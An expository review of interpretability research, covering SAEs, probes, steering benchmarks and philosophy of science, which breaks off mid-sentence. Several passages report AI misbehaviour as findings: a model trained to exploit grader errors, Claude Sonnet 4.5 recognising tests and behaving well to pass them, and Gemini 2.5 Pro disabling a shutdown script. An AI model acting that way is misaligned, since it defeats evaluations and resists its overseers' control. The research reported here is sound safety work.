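Researchers usually remedy weak tests with interchange interventions, but these depend on a mapping between the algorithm's steps and the network's activations. Researchers often train this mapping to make the interventions succeed. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if there is no limit on how complicated the mapping can be, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so no information is lost, and that for every possible output, each layer has an activation that leads to it.

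Suppose the hypothesis is that a network adds *a* and *b* first and then adds *c*. If the input (1, 2, 3) produces a unique activation, a sufficiently flexible mapping can identify the input from that activation and compute 1 + 2 itself, so the sum appears to have been read from the network. When researchers change this sum from 3 to 9, the mapping only has to produce an activation that makes the rest of the network output 12, so the intervention succeeds even though the mapping did the first addition.

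This also happens with mappings that computers can learn in practice. Sutter and colleagues used a task in which a sentence introduces two people, one gives something to the other, and the model must fill in the recipient's name. Among the Pythia models they tried, only those with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet with a flexible mapping, the proposed algorithm passed all interchange tests on randomly initialised models of every size. On a small network that compares pairs of inputs, a flexible mapping scored over 80 per cent on interchange tests before the network was trained.

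The theorem guarantees only that a perfect mapping exists, and that mapping may be extremely overfitted. The experiments are more worrying because Sutter and colleagues tested the mapping on examples they had not used to train it.

Most researchers allow only linear mappings, which can rotate activation space but cannot act as lookup tables. Under this restriction, the random language models no longer fitted the algorithm, and the 410-million-parameter model came close to a perfect fit only after it had finished training. But the restriction assumes that networks store information along straight directions, and there is good evidence that they store some of it in other ways. Researchers who keep the restriction may miss that information, but dropping it may make the test uninformative. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a mapping to allow. An earlier debate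 about how powerful a probe should be allowed to be also ended without agreement.

Linear mappings can mislead too. In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda described an "interpretability illusion" that arises when researchers patch a single direction. Suppose one neuron is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but nothing later in the network uses it. A second neuron is normally always 0, but would make the verb plural if active. A plural sentence gives the activation (1, 0) and a singular one (−1, 0). If researchers copy only the component along the diagonal (1, 1) from the plural sentence to the singular one, the result is (0, 1), which activates the second neuron and makes the verb plural. The intervention has combined an unused signal with a dormant pathway, but its effect could be mistaken for evidence that the network stores grammatical number along the diagonal.

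Defenders of the method replied that such a direction still lets researchers predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues think the disagreement disappears once each side states what it wants from an explanation. Someone who only wants to change the verb can use the diagonal, but it would be useless for monitoring how the network normally chooses a verb.

### Different dictionaries from different seeds

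Researchers can check the uniqueness of SAE features on large models by training the same SAE twice. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed, which sets an SAE's starting weights. For SAEs with about 131,000 entries on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features were shared across seeds. They saw the same effect in several layers of three language models and with two datasets. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise concludes that an SAE's functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

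Paulo and Belrose take this to mean that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, not a complete list of the features the model uses. The claim that a dictionary is incomplete is well supported, because if one were complete, the other could not contain so many other equally genuine features.

Overlap between seeds cannot show whether the unshared entries are false. They could be correct, because a model might have far more features than the SAE has entries. If it had 437,000 features, and each SAE picked 131,000 of them at random, two SAEs would share 30 per cent of their entries even if every entry were correct. The unshared entries could also be false, as in the known-feature test, where most types of SAE reconstructed the data well with directions that matched almost none of the true features.

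Stability is not a reliable sign of quality either, because a method can give the same wrong answer every time. Paulo and Belrose found that older SAEs, which are trained with a penalty on activity, agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at the same level of sparsity. But TopK SAEs recovered the most features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data.

### Unique, restricted or several explanations

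Researchers who find several explanations that pass the same tests can insist on narrowing them down to one. This is the natural choice for anyone who believes, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi do, that a network has exactly one explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that even if they are right, the evidence still has to single out that explanation. More varied interventions help, as with neurons A and B, and so do more detailed hypotheses, as with the permutations. Where neither is enough, the paper recommends reporting all the surviving explanations (tens of thousands in the XOR case) instead of whichever one the method returned.

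Another option is to add assumptions that exclude most rival explanations, for example that features are linear, that few are active at once or that circuits are small. Every practical method already does this, but the assumptions may then determine which explanation is accepted without anyone noticing. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity is enough, since it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different explanation because it uses one more neuron. Controls can make such assumptions less arbitrary. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the mapping needed for a perfect fit became simpler as the language model learned its task. If a hypothesis fits a trained network through a simple mapping, but fits a random network only through a complicated one, that is evidence for the hypothesis even if nobody can say exactly which mappings count as simple.

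The remaining option is to accept several explanations and choose among them by purpose. Physicists do this with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which make the same predictions in different terms. This works as long as the explanations agree about everything the user intends to do. "A alone" and "B alone" both predict the network's output perfectly, so either is good enough for forecasting. But if an engineer trusts "A alone" and deletes A to remove the behaviour, the network's output will not change.

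## Comparing an explanation's usefulness with simpler methods

Many researchers judge interpretability methods by practical tasks, such as detecting dangerous requests or changing what a model writes about. If a method reveals how a network works, it should help people do something they could not do before, or do a task better than they could with a simpler method. Success on these tasks is harder to fake than a good score for reconstruction or labelling, because an engineer who relies on a wrong explanation will eventually attempt a repair that does not work.

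Whether an explanation is useful depends mostly on how it compares with a simpler method, called the baseline. A spam detector that uses SAE features may catch 95 per cent of spam, but this is no evidence that SAEs are useful if a program that counts suspicious words catches just as much.

Even if an explanation beat the baselines, that would not prove it true. In the earlier example of two neurons and a plural verb, steering along the diagonal produces the intended verb by a route that the network never normally takes. A true explanation may also have no use yet. The rotation account of modular addition is among the best-tested in the field, but nobody needs a neural network to do modular addition. Uses sometimes come later. According to *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, which are an alternative to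 the transformer.

### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether SAEs help detect harmful requests in prompts. An ordinary linear probe computes a weighted sum of all the activations, so it can pick up accidental properties of its training examples. The researchers expected a probe restricted to a few SAE features to rely on the concepts that matter, and so to work better on unfamiliar prompts.

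The researchers used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and 4,046 training prompts. The harmful prompts came from the HarmBench collection and the harmless ones from Alpaca. To make the task harder, the researchers added jailbreaks, texts designed to stop a model from refusing. They also turned some harmful-looking prompts into innocent ones, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The 3,850 unfamiliar test prompts came from other collections and included new jailbreaks and new ways of making harmful-looking prompts innocent, such as asking the model to repeat the text in capitals.

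The measure was the AUC, the probability that a probe gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single SAE feature could not fit even the training data. With about 20 features, an SAE probe did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

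Another comparison suggests that one cause is that the SAE discards information that matters mainly on unfamiliar prompts. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves, the score fell by about 0.002 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

SAEs did help with the data. A feature active on question marks was one of the best at separating the two collections, because only the harmless one contained questions. The researchers removed this and similar differences before comparing the probes. The clean-up helped the linear probe too, which would presumably have learned the same accidental cues. The example also suggests a flaw in the original prediction. If an SAE has a feature for question marks as well as one for violence, restricting a probe to a few features does not stop it from relying on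 the wrong ones.

### Probes on 113 datasets

Harmful intent might be a poor task for SAEs. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, therefore collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page. They compared SAE probes with five standard classifiers that use the raw activations, including logistic regression (a linear probe), nearest neighbours and a small neural network.

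Someone who tries many SAE probes and reports the best test result will find some wins by luck. The researchers avoided this with their "quiver of arrows" procedure. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and reported its score on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on validation data and 0.89 on test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. Adding the SAE probe to the options then lowers the reported score from 0.89 to 0.87, because the probe has the higher validation score but the lower test score.

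With plenty of balanced data, SAE probes scored highest in validation on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding them to the candidate methods slightly lowered the average test score. The researchers then made the tasks harder in ways that should favour a method with better concepts. They reduced the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer rare, or flipped up to half the labels. Adding SAE probes did not meaningfully improve the average score under any of these conditions.

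On eight datasets with altered test data, the SAE probes generally did worse than logistic regression. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A feature labelled as mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the test sentences into French, because it did not activate on the French phrase. The label accurately described the English passages it was based on, but the feature represented something narrower than the concept of a living room.

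The choice of baseline can decide the result. Researchers at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each feature's highest activity anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, the share of datasets on which SAE probes beat the competing probes rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. But the competing probes used only the last word or word piece. When they too could combine information from the whole text, the share fell to 8.7 per cent.

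They also found that a single SAE feature could reveal errors in a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models suggested that a quarter of the labels were wrong. Logistic regression could also find such errors, but the single feature was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences, presumably because a classifier with one input has little capacity to learn the mistakes.

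### Steering on AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested steering as well as detection. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models and asked each method to make the model mention a concept while answering an unrelated instruction. A language model rated every answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

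score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a method gets no credit for output about the Golden Gate Bridge that doesn't address the question.

One simple baseline, difference in means, finds a steering direction by averaging the model's activations on texts that contain a concept and subtracting the average on texts that don't. Another, LoRA, fine-tunes the model by training a small set of extra weights, which takes fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning.

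| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with a matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best fits labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering the model. A direction that is excellent for detecting a concept in the activations can therefore be nearly useless for changing what the model does with it. Using labelled examples to choose SAE features greatly improved detection but not steering.

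Later work partly reversed the steering result. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes features that respond to certain words in the input from features that make the model produce certain words. When the researchers strengthened a feature that was active on the word "primary", the model eventually kept repeating "school", as if completing "primary school". When they strengthened a feature that promoted "hair", the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair. Few features scored highly in both roles, so the researchers measured how much each feature affected the model's output and kept only the features with a large effect.

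| Steering score on Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, new set-up without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, only features with a large effect | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Much of the gain in layer 31 came before any selection. The comparison with LoRA also favours the SAEs, because the filter removes concepts for which the SAE has no effective feature, while LoRA's average includes them.

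Better labels help too. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched SAE features to the tags that people put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the best 50 matches. On several forums, steering with these features came close to the published LoRA score. Steering worked nearly as well when they skipped the test of a feature's effect on the output, so features that matched a tag well usually also steered towards it. The AxBench concepts came from automatic labels, and Wu and colleagues had acknowledged that poor labels partly explained the SAEs' low scores. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) concludes that picking the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best way to steer.

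These results show that SAE features can steer a model more effectively than had been thought, but prompting still works much better. Prompting is an unusually strong baseline because companies train models to follow instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" and expect it to be more useful for checking what a feature does than in products. An engineer who needs a particular concept may also find that no suitable feature exists.

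### Whether a perfect dictionary would have won

In a reply posted under the DeepMind report, Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable concepts might not produce probes that generalise better. He thought the probing test addressed a different hypothesis, that classifiers generalise better if they depend on only a few sensible concepts. This hypothesis is not specific to SAEs or even to neural networks, and he thought the arguments for it had been fairly weak from the start.

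How much a failure to beat a linear probe counts against SAEs depends on how likely a good SAE was to beat it. Suppose we think an SAE has an even chance of being good, and that a bad one would beat the probe 10 per cent of the time. If a good one would beat it 60 per cent of the time, a failure lowers the chance that the SAE is good from 50 to 31 per cent. If a good one would beat it only 20 per cent of the time, a failure lowers that chance only to 47 per cent.

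Neel Nanda, who worked on both probing studies, answered that he had changed his mind on more evidence than this one test. Several practical tests had failed, SAEs had other known defects, and the few successes seemed narrow or contrived. He also thought that failure on tasks people care about should count against a method, whatever the reason for it. Weak evidence does accumulate, and with the less favourable numbers above, five independent failures would lower the chance from 50 to 36 per cent. But the failures were not fully independent, since the DeepMind test, the study of 113 datasets and AxBench all relied mainly on Gemma Scope, a single family of SAEs.

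Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested what a perfect dictionary could do by generating activations from known features. In a simple version, features 1 and 2 occur together in training, as do features 2 and 3, but features 1 and 3 never do. The task is to tell whether feature 1 is strong. A linear probe can do well in training by relying partly on feature 2, but it then fails when feature 1 appears with feature 3.

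A method that was given the true dictionary and searched separately for the best sparse combination on each input was about 97 per cent accurate on new combinations. A classical algorithm that had to learn the dictionary reached 92 per cent with up to 500 features, compared with 83 per cent for the linear probe. With many more features, it was less accurate than the probe. SAEs had no consistent advantage over the probe at any size. The directions they learned were substantially wrong, and a better method of choosing the active entries did not make up for this.

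A correct dictionary can therefore help with unfamiliar data, at least when the property to detect is one of the features. Harmful intent may not be one, so Marks's objection still applies to the DeepMind test. The differences were small on ordinary text. Average accuracy on eight classification tasks with Gemma 2 2B was 95.8 per cent for the classical algorithm, 95.6 for the linear probe and 94.6 for the SAE. These tasks did not involve new combinations of concepts, because no public benchmark withholds such combinations.

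Marks would consider the test fairer if people used their understanding to decide which SAE features a classifier may rely on. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar, using a language model instead of people. The model ranked eight features by their relevance to a task, and the researchers dropped the less relevant ones. This raised the AUC on unfamiliar data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, far less than the drop in the probes' AUC when the data changed.

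### A hidden goal and a model that recognised its tests

Interpretability has done better when investigators did not know in advance what to look for. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal of doing whatever it predicted would score highly with the automated graders used in training, including exploiting the graders' errors. Four teams who did not know the goal then investigated the model. Three found it using SAEs, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and analysis of the training data. The fourth team failed; it could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data.

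This is a direct test of whether people can find out something important about a model, and the organisers know the correct answer. It does not isolate what SAEs contributed, because the successful teams could combine several methods. Marks later acknowledged that semantic search, which finds texts by their meaning, was also a good baseline in this game. He took this mainly as a sign that understanding training data without interpretability is easier than he had thought. An auditor who has the model but not its training data could not use that baseline.

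*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes an example from outside games, involving Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0 per cent, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well in order to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the model's activations associated with this recognition. When the team subtracted that direction during a repeat of the tests, the measured rate rose to about 8 per cent.

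The team did this without mapping the model's circuits. Researchers had developed SAEs partly in the hope of finding cleaner directions, but SAEs did not beat the plain steering vector. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a sympathetic review of the DeepMind essay, cites the case as proof that simple tools can reveal behaviour that elaborate methods miss.

The 8 per cent figure is less certain than the conclusion that the original 0 per cent was misleading. Steering only partly removed the problem. The model may still have recognised some tests, so the true rate could be higher. Steering can also disturb a model in unrelated ways, which could raise the measured rate.

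### Proxy tasks and Goodhart's law

Researchers usually cannot test directly whether a method will make future AI systems safer. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing an intermediate goal, which it calls a North Star, and then a proxy task that gives measurable feedback on today's models. If the North Star is to find out whether a model is secretly working against its developers, the proxy task might be to uncover an objective that other researchers have planted in a model. Before starting, researchers should ask whether success on the proxy task would make them more confident of progress towards the North Star, and then try the simplest methods first.

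The DeepMind team drew this advice partly from its own SAE research. In 2024, it measured progress mainly by how accurately an SAE could reconstruct activations with a given number of active entries. The scores improved, but nobody knew how small the error had to be before an SAE became useful. In hindsight, the team felt it had learned little about its original question in the first six months. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs released over about two years and found no statistically significant improvement in probing.

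Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. Suppose 100 lie detectors differ in real quality, and quirks of the benchmark add an equally large random variation to their scores. The highest score will typically be about 3.5 standard deviations of real quality above the average, but only half of that lead will reflect real quality. If the quirks vary three times as much as quality does, only a tenth of the lead will. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of a detector that catches a model only when the model writes something like "I should lie now". Such a detector could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss every model that lies competently.

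Testing the winning method on different data can reveal part of the problem, as the unfamiliar prompts did for SAE probes. Researchers can also look for ways to do well on the proxy without achieving the goal, and replace the proxy when they find one. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* still calls this drift between proxy and goal the main risk in the DeepMind approach, because it grows as people optimise harder for the proxy.

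Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, makes the more basic objection that researchers must commit either to understanding the machine or to improving a metric. The two goals can overlap, because a proxy task can require understanding. The DeepMind team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving mathematics problems, sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. Judging by its written reasoning, the model seemed confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown had priority. If so, a clearer prompt should stop the behaviour. When the researchers stated that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

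This prediction could have failed, so its success supports the explanation. But the explanation describes only the model's behaviour, as "add and take the remainder" does for clock arithmetic. A proxy for mechanistic understanding must also include interventions inside the network, such as the swap of Texas for California.

### Unknown and known concepts

The mixed record of SAEs is easier to understand if we separate tasks by whether the relevant concept is known at the start. *Position* points out that in probing and steering, someone names the concept first and the method has to act on it. In an audit, or in research on how a model writes a rhyme, the task is to find the right concept. The paper argues that SAEs are better suited to finding concepts, and the results so far mostly support this. Nanda also said that most of the interesting applications of SAEs were in discovery.

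Someone who can name a concept can usually collect examples of it and train a linear probe on them. The probe can use all the information in the activations, while a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has already discarded some of it. Without a named concept, researchers have no examples to train a probe on, but an SAE can still give them a long list of candidate concepts. Errors in the list do less harm because people can check each candidate by other means.

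Rajiv Movva, a co-author of *Position*, and colleagues used SAEs in this way to find out which headlines attract readers. They trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected features that predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. They could then label which headlines fit each description and test whether the description predicted engagement, without using the SAE again. This produced a larger number of statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, word counts or simply asking a language model. But the success of semantic search in the auditing game shows that discovery needs baselines as much as detection does.

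Some tasks fit neither category because people know what they are looking for but have no data that isolate it. Marks sees more value in these cases than in finding problems that nobody anticipated, to which he attributes only about 35 per cent of interpretability's expected value. For example, a model may have learned to give the answers it believes to be true, or the answers it expects its human judge to believe. The two behaviours match whenever the judge is right, so ordinary training examples cannot teach a probe to tell them apart. If an SAE had separate features for the two, a person might recognise the difference from the features' descriptions.

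In an earlier demonstration, Marks and colleagues used SAE features to remove the influence of gender from a classifier that predicted people's professions from their biographies, without any data that separated gender from profession. Deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too. Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought, but he doesn't accept that the general argument fails. Another participant in the discussion doubted that such data would often be unavailable in practice, because people willing to put that much work into interpretability could create the data instead.

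## Deciding whether failures are reason enough to give up a programme

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have performed worse than simpler methods on many practical tests and have other known defects. This may not be enough reason to stop working on them, since successful scientific programmes have had failures too. The philosophers Thomas Kuhn, Imre Lakatos and Larry Laudan studied when scientists drop a programme, or when they should, and would reach different verdicts on SAEs.

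Lakatos (1973), in the radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, argued that the simplest rule, rejecting a theory as soon as a test contradicts it, would have required physicists to reject the best theories in their field. When Newton published his theory of gravitation, everyone knew it could not properly explain the motion of the moon. Einstein's theory of relativity conflicted with a respected physicist's measurements in the year it appeared.

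The rule also has a logical flaw. Predictions follow from a theory only when it is combined with assumptions about instruments and conditions, so a failed prediction shows that the theory or at least one assumption is wrong, but not which. When an SAE does badly, the fault may lie in the idea that networks store features as directions, in how the SAE was trained, in its labels or in the test.

### Kuhn on anomalies and crisis

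In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn argued that scientists in a mature field share a paradigm, a set of concepts, methods and standards for good work. Most of the time they do "normal science", solving puzzles within the paradigm. Some puzzles resist solution and become anomalies. If enough accumulate, the field enters a crisis, in which researchers voice discontent, turn to philosophy and argue about basic assumptions. The crisis ends when most researchers move to a new paradigm that handles the anomalies better, and normal science resumes (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Thomas S. Kuhn (1922—1996)*).

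Anomalies alone do not make scientists give up a paradigm. In the chapter *The Response to Crisis*, Kuhn observes that scientists who face severe and prolonged anomalies may lose faith and consider alternatives, but "do not renounce the paradigm that has led them into crisis". Schindler discusses a standard example in *Beyond footnotes*. Physicists kept Newtonian mechanics even though it could not account for a slow drift in Mercury's orbit, which they had known about for decades before Einstein explained it.

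Kuhn mainly describes how scientists behave, which does not help an outsider decide whether they are right to carry on. But he introduced a unit of judgement larger than a single theory, the paradigm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Rationality*, this made it possible to distinguish revising a paradigm from rejecting it. Lakatos's "research programme" and Laudan's "research tradition" are units of the same kind.

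### Lakatos on good and bad repairs

Lakatos set out his rule in an essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970). Each programme has a hard core of assumptions that its researchers have decided not to give up, and a protective belt of other assumptions that they change when a prediction fails. The hard core of Newton's programme was his three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. If a planet strayed from its predicted path, Newtonians revised their assumptions about how the atmosphere bends light, or looked for an unknown planet.

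A programme also includes a plan for developing its models. Newton began with one point-like planet and a fixed sun, then let both revolve around their common centre of gravity, and later added more planets, gave them size and let them pull on one another. He knew the early models were false, and he knew roughly how he would improve them. While such a plan is working, scientists can reasonably set many anomalies aside.

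Since changes in the protective belt can save any theory, Lakatos asked which changes count as progress. A new version supersedes an old one if it meets three conditions:

- It predicts new facts, which the old version made improbable or ruled out.
- It explains everything that the old version explained successfully.
- Tests confirm some of the new predictions.

A series of versions is progressive if each predicts something new and tests occasionally confirm these predictions. Otherwise it is degenerating. Lakatos's favourite success was Halley's use of Newton's theory to predict a comet's return decades in advance. His example of degeneration is the later work on Niels Bohr's model of the atom. For certain molecules, the theory gave frequencies proportional to (*m* + 1)² − *m*², or 1, 3, 5 and so on for *m* = 0, 1, 2. When this proved wrong, Bohr's followers replaced *m*² with *m*(*m* +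 1), which gives 2, 4, 6. The new formula fitted the data, but they had no independent reason for it. Wave mechanics, the rival that replaced Bohr's programme, later explained such changes. An ad hoc change can therefore be correct, but its fit to the known data is no evidence for the programme it was made to save.

Lakatos thought that only a rival could eliminate a degenerating programme, by explaining the programme's successes and going on to predict more. He illustrated the danger of giving up early with William Prout's 1815 proposal that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Chlorine, at about 35.5, was an obvious exception. Prout's followers blamed impure samples and spent decades improving purification methods. By 1860, the chemist Stas had concluded that the idea had no foundation. In the twentieth century, Rutherford's school showed that atoms of the same element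 can differ in weight and still be chemically inseparable. About three quarters of chlorine atoms weigh close to 35 and the rest close to 37, which gives an average of about 35.5.

The example is persuasive partly because we know that the programme recovered. Many others with equally stubborn defenders never did, and a researcher in 1860 could not have known whether this one would.

### Feyerabend's objection and Lakatos's reply

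Paul Feyerabend, writing in the same volume edited by Lakatos and Musgrave, objected that without a time limit Lakatos's standards have no practical force and are only a "verbal ornament". He argued that what looks like degeneration may be the start of a much longer advance. But any limit is open to the objection Lakatos himself raised against instant rejection: "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" A limit of 45 years, for example, would have ended Prout's programme in 1860.

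Lakatos replied, in *History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions*, that Feyerabend had confused appraising a programme with advising scientists what to do. In Lakatos's view, scientists may rationally stay with a degenerating programme even after a rival has overtaken it, as long as they admit its poor record. Taking this risk is irrational only if they deceive themselves about it. But he also held that journals should reject papers that merely explain failures away, and that research foundations should refuse to fund such work.

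This is a good answer for the individual scientist, but it leaves the problem to the foundation, which has to decide by a deadline. Lakatos conceded that such decisions require common sense. Schindler points out that Lakatos also left open when philosophers should overrule scientists who keep working on a degenerating programme, and argues that Lakatos's account is no more rational than Kuhn's.

Funders can still use the rule if they ask for predictions in advance. At the start of a grant, the funder and the research team can agree on a result that the programme predicts and its rivals do not, with the grant's end date as the deadline. The date is arbitrary, but if the result fails to appear by then, the programme's record is visibly worse.

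### Laudan on accepting and pursuing

Laudan, in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it as true, from pursuing it, which means working on it. He judged a research tradition by how effectively its theories solve problems. Solved problems count in their favour, while anomalies and conceptual problems, such as contradictions or unclear basic terms, count against them, each weighted by importance. He argued that scientists should accept the tradition that is most effective now, but may rationally pursue the one with the highest rate of progress. Von Eckardt (1990), in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, describes this rate as the tradition's problem-solving effectiveness over time.

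Suppose an old tradition has earned 40 points for solved problems and lost 15 for unsolved ones. Its score is 25, up from 24 three years ago. A new tradition has earned 9 and lost 3, so its score is 6, up from 0. Scientists should accept the old tradition and may pursue the new one without inconsistency.

The obvious difficulty is how to score progress. *In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality* (1978), a commentary on Laudan, notes that his approach requires someone to count and weigh solved problems. The pursuit rule also favours new traditions. These often solve their easiest problems first, so their early rate of progress may be a poor guide to how far they can go. Von Eckardt also criticised the rule, with cognitive science as the main test case.

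### Whether polysemantic neurons refuted a programme

The first major programme in mechanistic interpretability studied single neurons. In its early years, some researchers doubted that deep networks had any structure people could understand, so finding a neuron that detected something recognisable was a result in itself. Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, then became the programme's main anomaly. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* credits Nguyen and colleagues with first identifying them in deep artificial networks, in 2016, and Olah with first stressing, in 2018, how much trouble they caused. Neuroscientists had known of similar cells, which they described as having "mixed selectivity", perhaps since 1998.

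Olah and colleagues suggested superposition as a possible explanation in 2018, but little concrete progress followed until *Toy Models of Superposition* in 2022. In the meantime, researchers continued to study neurons and the circuits that connect them. Kuhn would have expected this, since they had an anomaly but nothing to replace the programme with.

Whether the anomaly refuted the programme depends on what we count as its hard core. If the core was the claim that each neuron stands for one thing, polysemantic neurons refuted it, and superposition belongs to a rival programme. If the core was the claim that networks represent features and connect them into circuits, the idea of one neuron per feature was part of the protective belt, which superposition repaired. The second reading fits the record better. *Zoom In*, the 2020 paper that reported the neuron that responds to both cats and cars,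 already defined features as directions that could combine many neurons. Later work on sparse dictionaries kept both features and circuits. The boundary between core and belt was probably never sharp, and Lakatos thought that a hard core develops slowly, by trial and error.

This was a good repair by Lakatos's standard, because superposition implied things that the older view did not. Whether features overlap in a network should depend on how rarely they are active, and the toy models confirmed this. A dictionary with more entries than the layer has neurons should also contain entries with a single meaning, and Bricken and colleagues found many. These predictions about artificial networks were new, although the ideas behind them were already known in neuroscience, where Olshausen and Field had worked on sparse coding in the 1990s.

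Later controls weakened the second confirmation. SAEs trained on large language models with random weights also produce entries that are easy to label, so such entries would probably have turned up even if trained networks did not store their features in superposition. Lakatos emphasised that scientists often recognise a decisive failure only in hindsight, and this case shows they can also learn later that a success was weaker evidence than it seemed.

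### The anomalies of sparse dictionaries

The SAE programme soon had anomalies of its own. Lee Sharkey, the interpretability researcher who wrote *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, considers the lack of a satisfactory definition of a feature a particularly serious anomaly, and believes that many of the field's other conceptual problems follow from it. In Laudan's terms it is a conceptual problem, because no experiment has failed. But without a definition, nobody can tell whether a dictionary with different entries contains the wrong features or describes the right ones differently.

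Jang's *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science* illustrates feature splitting with a medium-sized sparse autoencoder (SAE) whose dictionary has an entry for dogs. A larger SAE might have separate entries for golden retrievers, poodles and German shepherds, and an even larger one might have an entry for wet golden retrievers. Small dictionaries leave features out, and the entries in large ones can often be divided further, so no size gives a natural list of features.

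Absorption, a different fault that Chanin and colleagues described in 2024, occurs when an entry that seems to represent a general property fails to activate on some examples because a more specific entry already includes that property. Suppose a network represents "begins with S" by a direction *p* and the word "short" by a direction *q* at right angles to it, both of length one. On the word "short", the activation is *p* + *q*. A dictionary with the entries *p* and *q* needs both, each with an activity of 1, so the sparsity penalty is 2α. If an entry pointing along *p* + *q* replaces *q*, that entry alone reconstructs the activation perfectly with an activity of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41α. The encoder can learn to switch off the "begins with S" entry on this word, and training favours that solution because its penalty is lower.

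Anyone who relied on the entry to detect words beginning with S would miss "short", although the entry's label might look right on nearly every passage they checked. More training does not help, because the faulty dictionary has the lower loss. Sharkey therefore takes splitting and absorption as signs that sparsity is the wrong thing to optimise for.

Some features also seem to need more than one direction. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, with Sunday next to Monday, which takes at least two dimensions. An SAE can give each day its own entry, but the list of entries doesn't show that the days form a circle. Researchers have no general way to identify these features or to tell where one ends and another begins.

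Superposition explains why a network might squeeze features for the seven days of the week into a plane and spread them out to limit interference. The need to limit interference does not by itself explain why Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday. If the days are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbouring directions have a cosine similarity of 0.62, and shuffling the days would leave the same set of similarities. The explanation for their order may have to come from what the network does with them, such as counting forward from a given day.

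Finally, it is unclear what it means for a feature to span several layers or attention heads. Researchers have proposed partial solutions, but Sharkey argues that these either conflict with one another or do not address the other anomalies.

### How researchers repaired shrinkage

Researchers have dealt more successfully with shrinkage, the tendency of an SAE to underestimate how strongly features are active. It follows directly from the penalty on total activity. Suppose a single feature is active with strength *a*, and the matching entry points in exactly the right direction. If the SAE gives this entry an activity of *c*, the loss is

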